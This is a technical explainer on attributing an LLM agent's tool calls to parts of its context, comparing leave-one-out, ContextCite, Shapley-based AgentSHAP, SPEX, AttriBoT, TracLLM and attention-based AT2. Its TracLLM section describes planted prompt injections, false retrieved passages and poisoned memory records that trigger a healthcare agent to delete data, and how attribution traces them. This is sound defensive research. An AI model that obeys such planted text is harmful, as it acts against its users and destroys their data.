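Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear assumption to fail when many pieces contain the same information, and the refund example shows how quickly this happens. With one copy of the policy in the context, the complaint and the policy would each score 0.44. With two copies, each copy scores 0.22. With five, each copy scores about 0.03 (0.14 in total), and the complaint scores 0.85. Random deletion removes all five copies in only one subset out of 32, so the fit contains almost no evidence that the policy matters.

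Yuan and colleagues found that credit is split in the same way in long documents that state a fact more than once. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* raises the opposite concern, that repetition inflates credit. This doesn't happen with random deletion in the refund example, where the policy's total share stays the same at first, then shrinks as copies accumulate.

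Copies in the model's memory may cause similar trouble. Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 deletions per claim, in their test of whether attribution can tell retrieved answers from remembered ones. It scored 0.507 (uncertainty interval 0.41 to 0.61), where 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims, so the difference may be noise. They again blame redundancy, which sampling more subsets doesn't remove.

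Pieces that work only together cause a different problem. Suppose a call needs five pieces at once: a request, an order record, a policy, a customer's status and a confirmation. A random subset keeps all five with probability 1/32. With 32 random subsets, there is a 36% chance that none keeps all five. The call would then be unlikely in every sampled context, and the linear model could score all five pieces near zero even though the call depends on each of them.

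When the weights are for individual words, their signs can also be misleading. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately score both "never" and "fails" as positive, even though "fails" is positive only because "never" comes before it.

More deletions don't fix this kind of error. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared a LASSO fit like ContextCite's with a fit based on decision trees, which can represent combinations of pieces. It tested both fits on 1,000 new random maskings per input, in tasks that included question answering with Llama models. For an input with 100 pieces, the number of maskings used for fitting would range from about 1,300 to 5,300, far more than ContextCite's usual 32 to 256. The linear fit stopped improving while the tree-based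 fit kept getting better, and on average the trees were about 15% to 25% more accurate. The linear fit had therefore already captured most of what the trees did, so interactions matter in real contexts, but linear scores still have some value.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few deletions and checking whether the fitted model predicts them. This takes little computation, and it would reveal a bad fit like the one for the refund if someone looked at the size of the errors as well as the rank correlation.

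### Different samples, different scores

The refund weights above are exact because the fit used every subset. A context of 20 pieces or more requires sampling, and another random seed (the number that determines which subsets the program draws) then gives different weights. For subsets that keep each piece with probability 1/2, the standard error of a weight is roughly

s / (0.5 × √n)

where s is the typical error of the linear model and n the number of deletions. In the refund example s is 0.22, so 64 random deletions give each weight a standard error of about 0.055. One run might score B at 0.26 and C at 0.20, and the next might reverse them. Each comes out ahead in half of all runs, and in about a third of runs the gap exceeds 0.055, a quarter of either weight. An engineer who concluded from one run that the developer's instruction mattered more than the policy lookup would be reading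 noise.

The weights vary between seeds because the linear model is wrong by different amounts on different subsets, and each sample contains a different mix of those errors. The language model adds none of this variation, because ContextCite only rescores the recorded call. If the effects of A, B and C added up, s would be zero and any large enough sample would give the same weights. Large variation between seeds therefore suggests that pieces interact or that there are too few deletions.

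Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't report how much ContextCite's scores vary between runs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists such variation as a known defect of LIME, a related method, and attributes it to the random generation of samples. Researchers commonly measure this variation by repeating the explanation several times and averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for LIME on document images. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports figures of this kind for Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model as LIME does but weights the samples differently. With 25 to 200 samples, the rankings of input tokens from different seeds had a correlation of only 0.16. Raising it above 0.40, which still indicates only moderate agreement, usually took thousands of model evaluations.

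*ITL-LIME* (2025) reports much better agreement for standard LIME on classifiers that aren't language models. The features selected in repeated runs overlapped by 79% in one setting and 87% in another, and variants with more careful sampling reached 91% to 97% in the first setting. These figures aren't directly comparable with the lower ones, because selecting the same few features twice is easier than ranking every token in the same order. If the pieces are words, the lower figures are probably the better guide for a tool call. ContextCite's sentence-level scores may be steadier, because there are fewer of them and most are close to zero.

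Explanations also change when the input changes slightly, even without random sampling. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied leave-one-out to six models that classified reviews and news, and measured how often the top-scoring word changed after typos, deleted or reordered words, synonyms and paraphrases. The top word changed in 8% of cases for Llama 70B and about 15% for generative models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 47% for BERT and RoBERTa, two older models built for tasks such as classification. For the generative models, the top word changed most often when words were deleted or reordered, in 20% to 22% of cases. Synonyms and paraphrases changed it only about 2% of the time.

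For the generative models, the top word changed in 7.5% to 13.3% of cases where the predicted label stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues compared LIME with leave-one-out only on BERT, using 180 reviews, and found that the top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out. LIME's sampling may account for some of the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Knab and colleagues note that a person looking at an unstable explanation can't tell whether the instability comes from the explanation method or from the model.

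If a reworded tool result makes the model rely on a different sentence, a faithful explanation should change too. But if two runs on the same context and call give substantially different scores, at least one set is wrong. Averaging over many seeds, or using more deletions in a single fit, reduces this error. In the refund example, 256 deletions would halve the standard error to just under 0.03. The scores for B and C would settle near 0.22 each, and the linear model would still predict a 0.46 chance of a refund from the complaint alone.

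## How AgentSHAP divides credit among tools

The linear fit gave the complaint a weight of 0.66 and each of the two copies of the refund rule a weight of 0.22. These weights add up to 1.10, but the three pieces together raise the probability of the refund by only 0.88. Shapley values would add up to exactly 0.88. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the early 1950s to divide what players in a cooperative game earn jointly. AgentSHAP applies it to the tools of an LLM agent.

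### The Shapley value and SHAP

A cooperative game has n players and a function v that gives the worth of every subset of them. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that excludes player i. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S. With three players, the first bracket is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other players, and 1/6 when S contains only one of them.

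Shapley began with conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives three. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, with nothing for players who never contribute. Symmetry requires that relabelling the players doesn't change what each one gets, so two players who add the same amount to every subset receive equal shares. Linearity requires that when two games are added, each player's shares add too. This is convenient for tool calls because Shapley values computed separately for each part of a call's log-probability, such as the function name or the arguments, add up to the values for the whole call.

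Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into mainstream machine learning as SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the input's features, and a subset's worth is the model's expected output given the features in that subset. They showed that LIME and five other methods explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, and that Shapley values are the only such scores with three properties they considered desirable, including that the scores add up to the prediction.

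### Running an agent with some of its tools

An agent's log records which tools it called, but not how much each one mattered to the answer. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, set out to measure this. The players are the tools the agent has available. The worth of a subset S is

v(S) = similarity(answer with only the tools in S, answer with all tools)

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. The method needs no token probabilities, so it works with commercial models.

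With eight tools there are 256 subsets. AgentSHAP first runs the agent with all eight to get the reference answer, then eight more times with one tool missing each time. The sampling ratio sets how many of the remaining 247 subsets to try. At a ratio of 0.5, AgentSHAP draws 123 of them at random. It runs the agent with each, compares the answers with the reference, and estimates the Shapley values from the differences. This takes 131 runs after the reference run, which Horovicz rounds to about 130. Running every subset would take 256.

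The number of subsets doubles with each extra tool, so sampling half of them would take about 524,000 runs for an agent with 20 tools. Keeping the number of runs near 130 would mean sampling only about 0.01% of the subsets.

Horovicz tested AgentSHAP with GPT-4o-mini on API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools, using questions that called for a calculator, a stock-price lookup or a Wikipedia search. The consistency experiment ran the procedure three times on each of nine questions, with three tools available. The expected tool always ranked first, and the scores from different runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.945. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because three tools have only eight subsets and the procedure tries most of them, leaving little sampling error to detect. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the scores. For the question "Calculate (5+6)*3",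 the calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 between runs.

Horovicz then added four irrelevant tools (an alarm, a reminder, a music player and a hotel-booking tool) to the original three. The expected tool scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones, and ranked first on six of the seven questions. This is a fair test for someone who wants to remove useless tools from an agent. But the expected tool is the one a person would pick, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

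In what Horovicz calls a test of faithfulness, removing the top-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring tool lowered it by 0.05. AgentSHAP had already made the same single removals, with the same similarity measure, when it computed the scores, so a large gap was likely. The experiment rules out gross errors, such as random scores, but it doesn't test the scores against new evidence.

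AgentSHAP estimates which available tool mattered to the final answer, so even perfect scores wouldn't show an engineer which text led to an unexpected call. In the refund example, removing issue_refund would change the answer a great deal, because the agent would have to tell the customer that it can't pay. The function would get a high score, but the engineer still wouldn't know whether the complaint, the developer's rule or the policy lookup had prompted the refund. Removing a tool also has several effects at once, since it deletes the tool's description from the context, prevents the call and removes any result that later steps would have used.

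AgentSHAP explains the agent's final answer, which creates a further problem for agents that act. Embeddings of "I have refunded $40" and "I have refunded $400" would probably be similar, but the difference matters to the business. Conversely, an agent that took the same action but described it differently would appear to have changed. Horovicz notes that AgentSHAP is also limited to one question and answer at a time and ignores the order of tool calls.

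### Equal shares for two copies of the rule

The players in the formula don't have to be tools. They can be pieces of context, with the probability of the recorded call as the worth of a subset. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* uses the steps of a trajectory as players. In the refund example, the players are the complaint (A), the rule in the developer's instructions (B) and the same rule in the policy lookup (C). They can arrive in six orders, and in each one the probability jumps by 0.88 as soon as the complaint and at least one copy of the rule are both present.

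| Order of arrival | Piece that completes the set |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the set in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0.587. B and C each complete it in one order, so each has a value of 0.147. The three values add up to 0.88.

This is a reasonable way to divide credit. B and C contain the same rule and would have the same effect in any context, so there is no basis for favouring one. Leave-one-out gave both zero, which would be hard to defend if there were credit to divide. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) points out that leave-one-out would likewise pay no royalties to either of two copyright owners who supplied nearly identical training data. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) similarly proves that when a model finds m identical solutions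 during training, the Shapley rule gives each exactly 1/m of the group's worth.

An engineer deciding what to change needs a prediction instead. The table compares the actual fall in the refund's probability with the fall suggested by adding up the Shapley values.

| Pieces removed | Actual fall | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.147 |
| C | 0 | 0.147 |
| A | 0.88 | 0.587 |
| B and C | 0.88 | 0.293 |
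| A and B | 0.88 | 0.733 |
| A, B and C | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Only the last row matches. A Shapley value averages over contexts in which various other pieces are missing, and B's 0.147 comes entirely from the one order in which the complaint is present and the policy lookup is not, a situation the agent was never in. Someone who deleted the developer's rule, expecting refunds to become somewhat rarer, would see no change.

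The Shapley values also predict the probabilities across all eight subsets less accurately than the earlier linear fit, accounting for about 64% of the variance against the fit's 73%. This is because Shapley values, as Lundberg and Lee proved, are a linear fit that must be exactly right for the full context and the empty one, which leaves less freedom to match the subsets in between. For the complaint alone, the Shapley values predict a refund probability of 0.61, but the true figure is 0.02. The loss of accuracy can be much larger on real text. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scores have predicted a model's output on randomly masked inputs less accurately than a constant equal to the average output would.

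As in the linear fit, extra copies of the rule shift credit from the policy to the complaint. The policy's total falls from 0.44 with one copy to 0.293 with two and 0.147 with five. One remedy is to use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players in known groups, which treat all the copies as a single player and then divide that player's share among them. With two copies, Owen values give the complaint 0.44 and each copy 0.22, but someone has to identify the groups first.

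### Leave-one-out as a substitute in teams of agents

Shapley values take much more computation than leave-one-out scores, so it would help to know when leave-one-out is good enough. *Agent That Matters*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tested this on teams of LLM agents with different jobs. The players were the agents in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, and the tasks came from two sets of programming problems. The paper found that leave-one-out was a reliable substitute for Shapley values in hierarchical teams like this one. The product manager was close to a veto player, since the team achieved little without it, while the quality-assurance engineer made almost no difference or did harm.

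*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this agreement on teams of agents doing crafting tasks in Minecraft, office work, web research and programming. The teams had at most six agents, few enough to compute Shapley values from every subset. Averaged over the tasks and team structures, the rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley scores was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on whether the experimenters removed an agent or changed it in some other way. The agreement was more stable when one agent was essential. When the experimenters kept that agent in place and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

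On the office tasks it was only 0.10 to 0.50. Two agents there had the same job, and having both was no better than having one. Leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, while the Shapley values reflected what agents contributed in smaller teams. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same failure when every agent has an identical clone. The same facts often recur in an agent's context, so it probably resembles these cases more than it resembles MetaGPT.

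Rank correlation can also hide an important disagreement. In the refund example, both methods rank A first, with B and C tied, so the correlation is 1. But leave-one-out implies that the policy had no effect, while the Shapley values give it a third of the credit.

For some purposes, the disagreement between methods is harmless. Lu and colleagues removed or altered agents in the order each method recommended and measured the team's performance along the way. The results were nearly the same with every method's ranking, including on the office tasks, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. This supports using leave-one-out to decide which agent to work on next. It gives less support for using the scores as explanations, because very different scores led to similarly good decisions.

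Both studies also tested a shortcut called introspective removal, in which the experimenter tells a model to treat an agent as absent instead of actually removing the agent. *Agent That Matters* asked models to disregard one agent's contribution and found that this didn't reproduce the effect of real removal. Lu and colleagues had a judging model estimate whether the team would have succeeded without certain agents. On the Minecraft tasks, between 30% and 52% of its predictions were wrong, mostly because it predicted success where the real team failed. GPT-5.4 judged no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and prompting techniques meant to improve judgement didn't reliably help.

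The shortcut used considerably more tokens than real removal in the workshop study, but less than a fifth as many in the longer paper, where the judge didn't rerun the team. Either way, these results are a reason to be cautious about asking an agent whether it would have issued the refund without the policy lookup. Its answer is generated text and may not match what happens when someone deletes the lookup.

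### Scoring groups of pieces

Horovicz acknowledges that AgentSHAP can't show when two tools achieve something together that neither achieves alone. Such effects seem to be common in agents. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tried all 32 combinations of five optional components in the instructions around a model and found 183 cases in which a component helped more when others were already present. A single score per component averages these effects away.

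The alternative is to score groups as well as single pieces. The refund example then has an exact description:

P(refund) = 0.02 + 0.88·AB + 0.88·AC − 0.88·ABC

Here AB is 1 when the complaint and the developer's rule are both present and 0 otherwise, and the other terms work the same way. The two positive terms show that the complaint needs a copy of the rule. The negative term cancels the double counting when both copies are present, which shows that they are redundant. The formula gives the right probability for all eight subsets. The Shapley values summarize it by dividing each term equally among its members, so A gets 0.44 + 0.44 − 0.293 = 0.587. The summary doesn't show which pieces work together and which can replace each other.

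Finding the terms is easy with three pieces, but a context of 100 pieces has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids checking them one by one. It assumes that only a few groups matter and that these are small, which Kang and colleagues found to be typical of language models. It writes the model's output for a deletion pattern S as

f(S) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|

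where T runs over all groups of pieces. Each term is positive or negative depending on whether S and T have an even or odd number of pieces in common, and F(T) is the size of that group's effect. Kang and colleagues prefer this form to products like AB because small errors in the measured outputs stay small, and the results can be converted to products afterwards.

SPEX chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver repair a garbled message. Each influential group leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, and a decoding algorithm identifies the group from that pattern. For 100 pieces and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

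ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that large groups rarely matter unless their subgroups do too. In 20 examples each of rating film reviews and matching images to captions, over 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one piece from an influential group were also influential. Decision trees suit this structure because they add one condition at a time. For the refund, a tree could check for the complaint first and then for each copy of the rule. ProxySPEX deletes random subsets, fits a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and calculates the group effects from the trees. About 200 effects describe the output as accurately as the full set of trees does.

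These methods can reveal causes that scores for individual inputs miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed this mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important group of three matched the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

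Knowing the groups also helps in choosing what to delete. Butler and colleagues used the fitted effects to search for the set of pieces whose removal together changes the output most. Removing the sets they found changed the output by over 20% more than removing sets chosen from the pieces' individual scores. For a tool call, this search could select both copies of a refund policy for removal together.

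Neither method has been shown to do this for agents. The text experiments cover film reviews and question answering with fairly small models. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises SPEX for its narrow range of test datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotations, because the annotators marked relevant text without grouping it into the combinations that SPEX reports. Kang and colleagues add that SPEX can fail when many groups matter at once, and that reading a long list of interactions is slow. ProxySPEX would also need roughly 2,000 runs to explain one call with a context of 100 pieces, compared with 100 deletions for leave-one-out.

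## What attribution costs on long contexts: TracLLM and AttriBoT

Even 100 deletions can take a long time, because the model has to reread nearly the whole context after each one. The compute an attribution needs depends on the number of model passes, each of which rescores the recorded call once, and on how much text each pass covers. Both grow as an agent works, since every tool result adds a piece to score and adds text to the other passes.

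### Counting passes and tokens

Suppose a context has n pieces of T tokens each, and the call is short enough to ignore.

For a context of n pieces with T tokens each, leave-one-out takes n + 1 passes, one over the full context and one for each deletion. Each deletion leaves n − 1 pieces, so the model processes n²T tokens in total. Fitting a surrogate model takes m passes, a number the experimenter chooses. ContextCite deletes about half the pieces in each pass, so the total is about mnT/2 tokens. Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by adding the pieces one at a time in random orders. Each order takes n passes, over one piece, then two, and so on up to n, for a total of n(n + 1)T/2 tokens.

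The table applies these formulas to 400 pieces of 500 tokens, a context of 200,000 tokens.

| Method | Passes | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 401 | 80 million |
| ContextCite, 32 deletions | 32 | 3.2 million |
| ContextCite, 256 deletions | 256 | 25.6 million |
| Shapley values, 1 order | 400 | 40 million |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 8,000 | 802 million |

On a context of ten pieces, a sample of 32 deletions would take about three times as many passes as leave-one-out. The surrogate needs less compute than the other two methods on long contexts because its sample can stay fixed, although a small sample only works when few pieces matter. Doubling the number of pieces doubles the tokens processed for the surrogate but roughly quadruples them for the other two methods. Token counts also understate the compute that long passes need, since the model compares each token with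 all the tokens before it.

### Why stored computation saves only half

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) aims to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires, first by reusing work the model has already done. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. A token's key and value depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. If two texts begin the same way, software can therefore compute the keys and values for the shared beginning once and store them for reuse.

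Deleting piece 300 of 400 leaves the stored results for pieces 1 to 299 valid. The results for pieces 301 to 400 cannot be reused, because above the first layer they contain information from piece 300, which would still influence the call. The model therefore has to process those 100 pieces again, compared with 399 after deleting the first piece and none after deleting the last.

Over all 400 deletions this comes to 39.9 million tokens, half the original total. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The saving is greater for later pieces. Scoring only the last 50 would take about 0.6 million tokens, but in agents the developer's instructions and tool definitions usually come first, where a deletion requires the most recomputation. Stored results barely help ContextCite, because when each piece has a 50% chance of being deleted, the first gap comes on average at the second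 piece.

### How AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out

AttriBoT adds three approximations, which an engineer can combine:

1. Hierarchical removal deletes whole paragraphs first and keeps the few with the highest scores. It joins these into a shorter context and deletes sentences from that.
2. Proxy modelling gives the large model's response to a smaller model and uses the smaller model's likelihoods.
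3. Proxy pruning uses the smaller model to choose the most promising pieces, then scores only those with the large model.

In the 400-piece example, hierarchical removal might use 40 groups of ten and keep three groups. The first stage processes 7.8 million tokens and the second about 0.4 million, together roughly a tenth of what deleting every piece separately would require. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduces computation by about another factor of nine, since the work per token is roughly proportional to model size.

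Liu and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The questions were about Wikipedia articles or scientific papers in the context. For each answer, they used a statistical test to find the pieces with unusually high exact scores, then checked whether the approximations ranked those pieces near the top. Some combinations ran more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and still matched it better than earlier attribution methods did. At that speed, scoring a response took about a thirtieth as long as generating it.

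The scores transferred well between models of the same family. On HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, sentence scores from Llama 8B correlated at 0.94 with those from Llama 70B. Scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.88. Most sentences have scores near zero, so a few large scores probably account for much of these correlations. Llama 8B's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of those that stood out under the 70B model. Proxies from another family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, still worked but matched somewhat less well.

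All of this evidence comes from question answering on fairly short texts. The dataset with the longest contexts averaged about 4,100 tokens, a fiftieth of the 200,000-token example. Liu and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other tasks, but they didn't test tool calls. CausalArmor relies on Gemma's scores holding for Gemini's tool calls, which these experiments don't cover.

### Two errors in a fast score

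A fast score can be wrong in two ways, which add up:

estimate − true influence = (estimate − exact score) + (exact score − true influence)

The AttriBoT experiments measure only the first error, how far a shortcut departs from exact leave-one-out. They wouldn't detect the second error in the refund example, where even a perfect approximation would reproduce the zeros that leave-one-out gives both copies of the refund rule. The comparison with ContextCite has the same limit. ContextCite's weights aren't meant to equal leave-one-out scores, so a poor match doesn't make them less faithful.

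Checking scores against human labels can also obscure the first error. Liu and colleagues compared the scores with the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators marked as important. A 300-fold speed-up lowered agreement with the annotators by only 10%, and the approximations stayed closer to these labels than to the large model's exact scores. The small models seem better at identifying the obvious evidence than at reproducing whatever is particular to the large model.

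The two errors can cancel out. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicated text before scoring. In the refund example, removing the policy lookup first would raise the remaining rule's score from zero to 0.88. That score is far from the rule's exact value in the context the agent read, but it better reflects what the refund depended on.

Liaw and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for the first error. Their method fades pieces out gradually instead of deleting them, and measures how the output's likelihood and its gradient change along random combinations of pieces. From these measurements it estimates every leave-one-out score at once. To reach an error proportional to ε, it needs a number of model evaluations proportional to

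√log(1/ε) / ε

This doesn't depend on the number of pieces, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that the effects of combining many small changes shrink quickly. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary pass because it computes derivatives.

Liaw and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. They scored that passage exactly and applied the new method only to the 11 irrelevant ones. The results fit the stability assumption, but the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and note that with 12 passages, deleting each one in turn may be faster.

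### TracLLM's search by groups

Someone investigating an attack may only need to find the responsible text, not score everything. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, use a search for this. The user chooses K, the number of pieces to find, and the search proceeds as follows:

1. It halves the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. It scores each group as if it were a single piece.
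3. It keeps the K groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It splits each remaining group in half and returns to the second step, until K single pieces are left.

With 400 pieces and K equal to 5, the search starts with eight groups of 50 and takes seven rounds, and the context shrinks as groups drop out. Using Shapley values with 20 orders, the model processes about 45 million tokens, an eighteenth of the 802 million needed without the search. Wang and colleagues timed both methods on a synthetic context of 40,000 words, split into 400 pieces of 100 words, and also found a ratio of 18 between the running times.

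TracLLM runs the search with three scoring methods: leave-one-out, Shapley values, and the probability of the output when a group is the only context. For Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions across the orders in which groups are added, on the grounds that a group that affects the output only alongside another group contributes little in many orders. It then doubles the leave-one-out scores and gives each piece the highest of its three scores.

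The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, and each method selected five pieces of the context. To test prompt injection, Wang and colleagues planted an instruction in five random places in a long document. To test false information, they planted five passages per question in a database and gave the model 50 retrieved passages. For one dataset of each kind, the table shows the share of selected pieces that contained planted text and the average time per output.

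| Method | Injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Time | False passages (NQ) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 72% | 411 s | 83% | 180 s |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 68% | 456 s | 82% | 152 s |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 95% | 1,876 s | 89% | 304 s |
| Each piece alone | 94% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |

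Leave-one-out does badly because deleting one planted copy leaves four others. Testing each piece alone does almost as well as TracLLM because every planted text could produce the output by itself, and it takes about a hundredth of the time. TracLLM's extra computation helps when texts act together. In another experiment on GPT-4o-mini, one planted text gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea." and another was an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM found 95% of the planted pieces, while testing each piece alone found 14%.

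Wang and colleagues also removed the text TracLLM had identified and ran the model again. With three instructions planted in the MuSiQue documents, this cut attack success from 77% to 3%. The test closest to a tool call used EHRAgent, a healthcare agent that draws on records of past tasks. Three of the 50 records in its context contained a trigger meant to make the agent delete data. Across five versions of the attack, TracLLM found at least 98% of the planted records, and removing the five records it chose cut attack success from 74–93% to at most 7%. This is good evidence that TracLLM finds text that caused an attack.

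The size of TracLLM's scores means much less. If TracLLM scored the three pieces of the refund example directly, the complaint would get 1.76, twice the rise in the refund's probability, because the method doubles the complaint's leave-one-out score of 0.88. Each copy of the rule would get about 0.73, compared with an exact Shapley value of 0.147.

### Pieces that a group search can lose

TracLLM's search is guaranteed to find every piece in a set if the output requires all of them or if any one of them is enough, provided that K is at least the size of the set and the Shapley values are exact. The refund fits neither case, because it needs the complaint and one of two copies of the rule.

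Suppose the developer's instructions and the complaint come at the start of a 400-piece context and the policy lookup comes near the end. The instructions and the complaint fall into the same group of 50, which is enough to produce the refund. Without that group, the complaint is missing and the lookup has no effect. The lookup's group therefore adds nothing in any order, and its Shapley value is zero. Leave-one-out and testing each group alone also score it zero. The search may well discard the lookup and report only the developer's copy of the rule, although the two copies have equal Shapley values when scored separately. This is an error of the first kind, caused by the grouping.

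AttriBoT's hierarchical removal can fail more completely. Suppose the context is split into 40 groups, the complaint and the two copies of the rule are each in a different group, and the method keeps three groups. Deleting the complaint's group lowers the refund's probability by 0.88. Deleting either group with a copy of the rule doesn't change the probability, so those two groups tie with the 37 irrelevant ones. If ties break at random, the method drops both copies about 90% of the time.

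The shortened context then contains the complaint but no rule, and the refund's probability is only 0.02. Deleting the complaint makes no difference, so it scores zero too, although its exact score is 0.88. The second error, leave-one-out's failure to credit duplicated text, has caused the first. An engineer could catch this by checking that the recorded call is still likely in the shortened context before trusting scores from it.

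### Focus-LIME and diluted scores

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to narrow the context first. It treats each word as a separate piece, and a contract may have 6,000 words. With a fixed budget of K samples and n pieces, there are K/n samples per piece. The paper argues that as n grows, the weights in the linear fit become so noisy that the real causes can't be distinguished from thousands of random scores, which it calls attribution dilution.

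Focus-LIME uses a smaller model to narrow the text from paragraphs to sentences. It then fits LIME on data from the model under study, varying only which of the selected words are removed. The rest of the document stays in place, whereas AttriBoT and TracLLM remove the groups they reject.

In the experiments, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 answered yes-or-no questions about contracts and scientific papers. Each method was scored by how much the probability of the original answer fell when the highest-scoring words were deleted. With ordinary LIME and 1,000 samples, the fall was zero even after 100 deletions. Using only the small model, with 10,000 samples, also gave zero. With Focus-LIME on GPT-4o and the contracts, deleting 100 words lowered the probability by 0.75. The average fall over 1 to 100 deletions was 0.48, compared with 0.49 for a version without the small model, so using the small model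 to choose the region made very little difference.

These results show that narrowing helps, but dilution may not be the only reason. If only a few words matter, going from 98 pieces to 6,000 should only about double the samples a sparse linear fit needs, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces. Ordinary LIME also deletes words throughout the contract, which can leave incoherent sentences. Focus-LIME both reduces the number of pieces and keeps most of the text readable, and the experiments don't show how much each change contributes. On film reviews averaging 228 words, narrowing improved the same measure by 11%, but this figure compares the full text with the best of many narrowed versions, which favours narrowing.

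Narrowing also changes what the score measures. If Focus-LIME selected the complaint and the developer's rule in the refund example but left the policy lookup in place, the rule's weight would fall from 0.22 in the ordinary linear fit to zero. The fixed text can substitute for selected text that is removed, so the scores move towards those of leave-one-out, which underrates duplicated text.

### Predicting deletions from attention

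A model's attention weights are another possible shortcut, because the model computes them anyway. When the model generates a token, each of its attention heads distributes weight over the earlier tokens and draws more information from those with more weight. Averaging over all heads gives scores that are accurate for some models and poor for others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how much to trust each head. Their method, AT2, scores a piece s as

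score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × attentionₕ(s)

where attentionₕ(s) is the weight head h gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients θₕ are the same for every input. To learn them, the method randomly masks parts of many training examples and chooses the coefficients whose scores best predict the changes in the response's probability.

Training AT2 took about 64,000 passes, from 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one pass. ContextCite with 32 deletions would need as many passes for 2,000 uses, so AT2 makes sense for someone who explains many calls by one model and has access to its weights.

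AT2 performed about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each example with many deletions. The tests covered summaries and answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and how a reasoning model's final response depended on its earlier thoughts. Training it on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. The first error therefore seems small on these tasks, though the tests didn't include tool calls. The second error remains, because AT2 learns from random deletions and adds up separate scores for each piece, so it has largely the same problem as ContextCite with pieces that affect the output only in combination.

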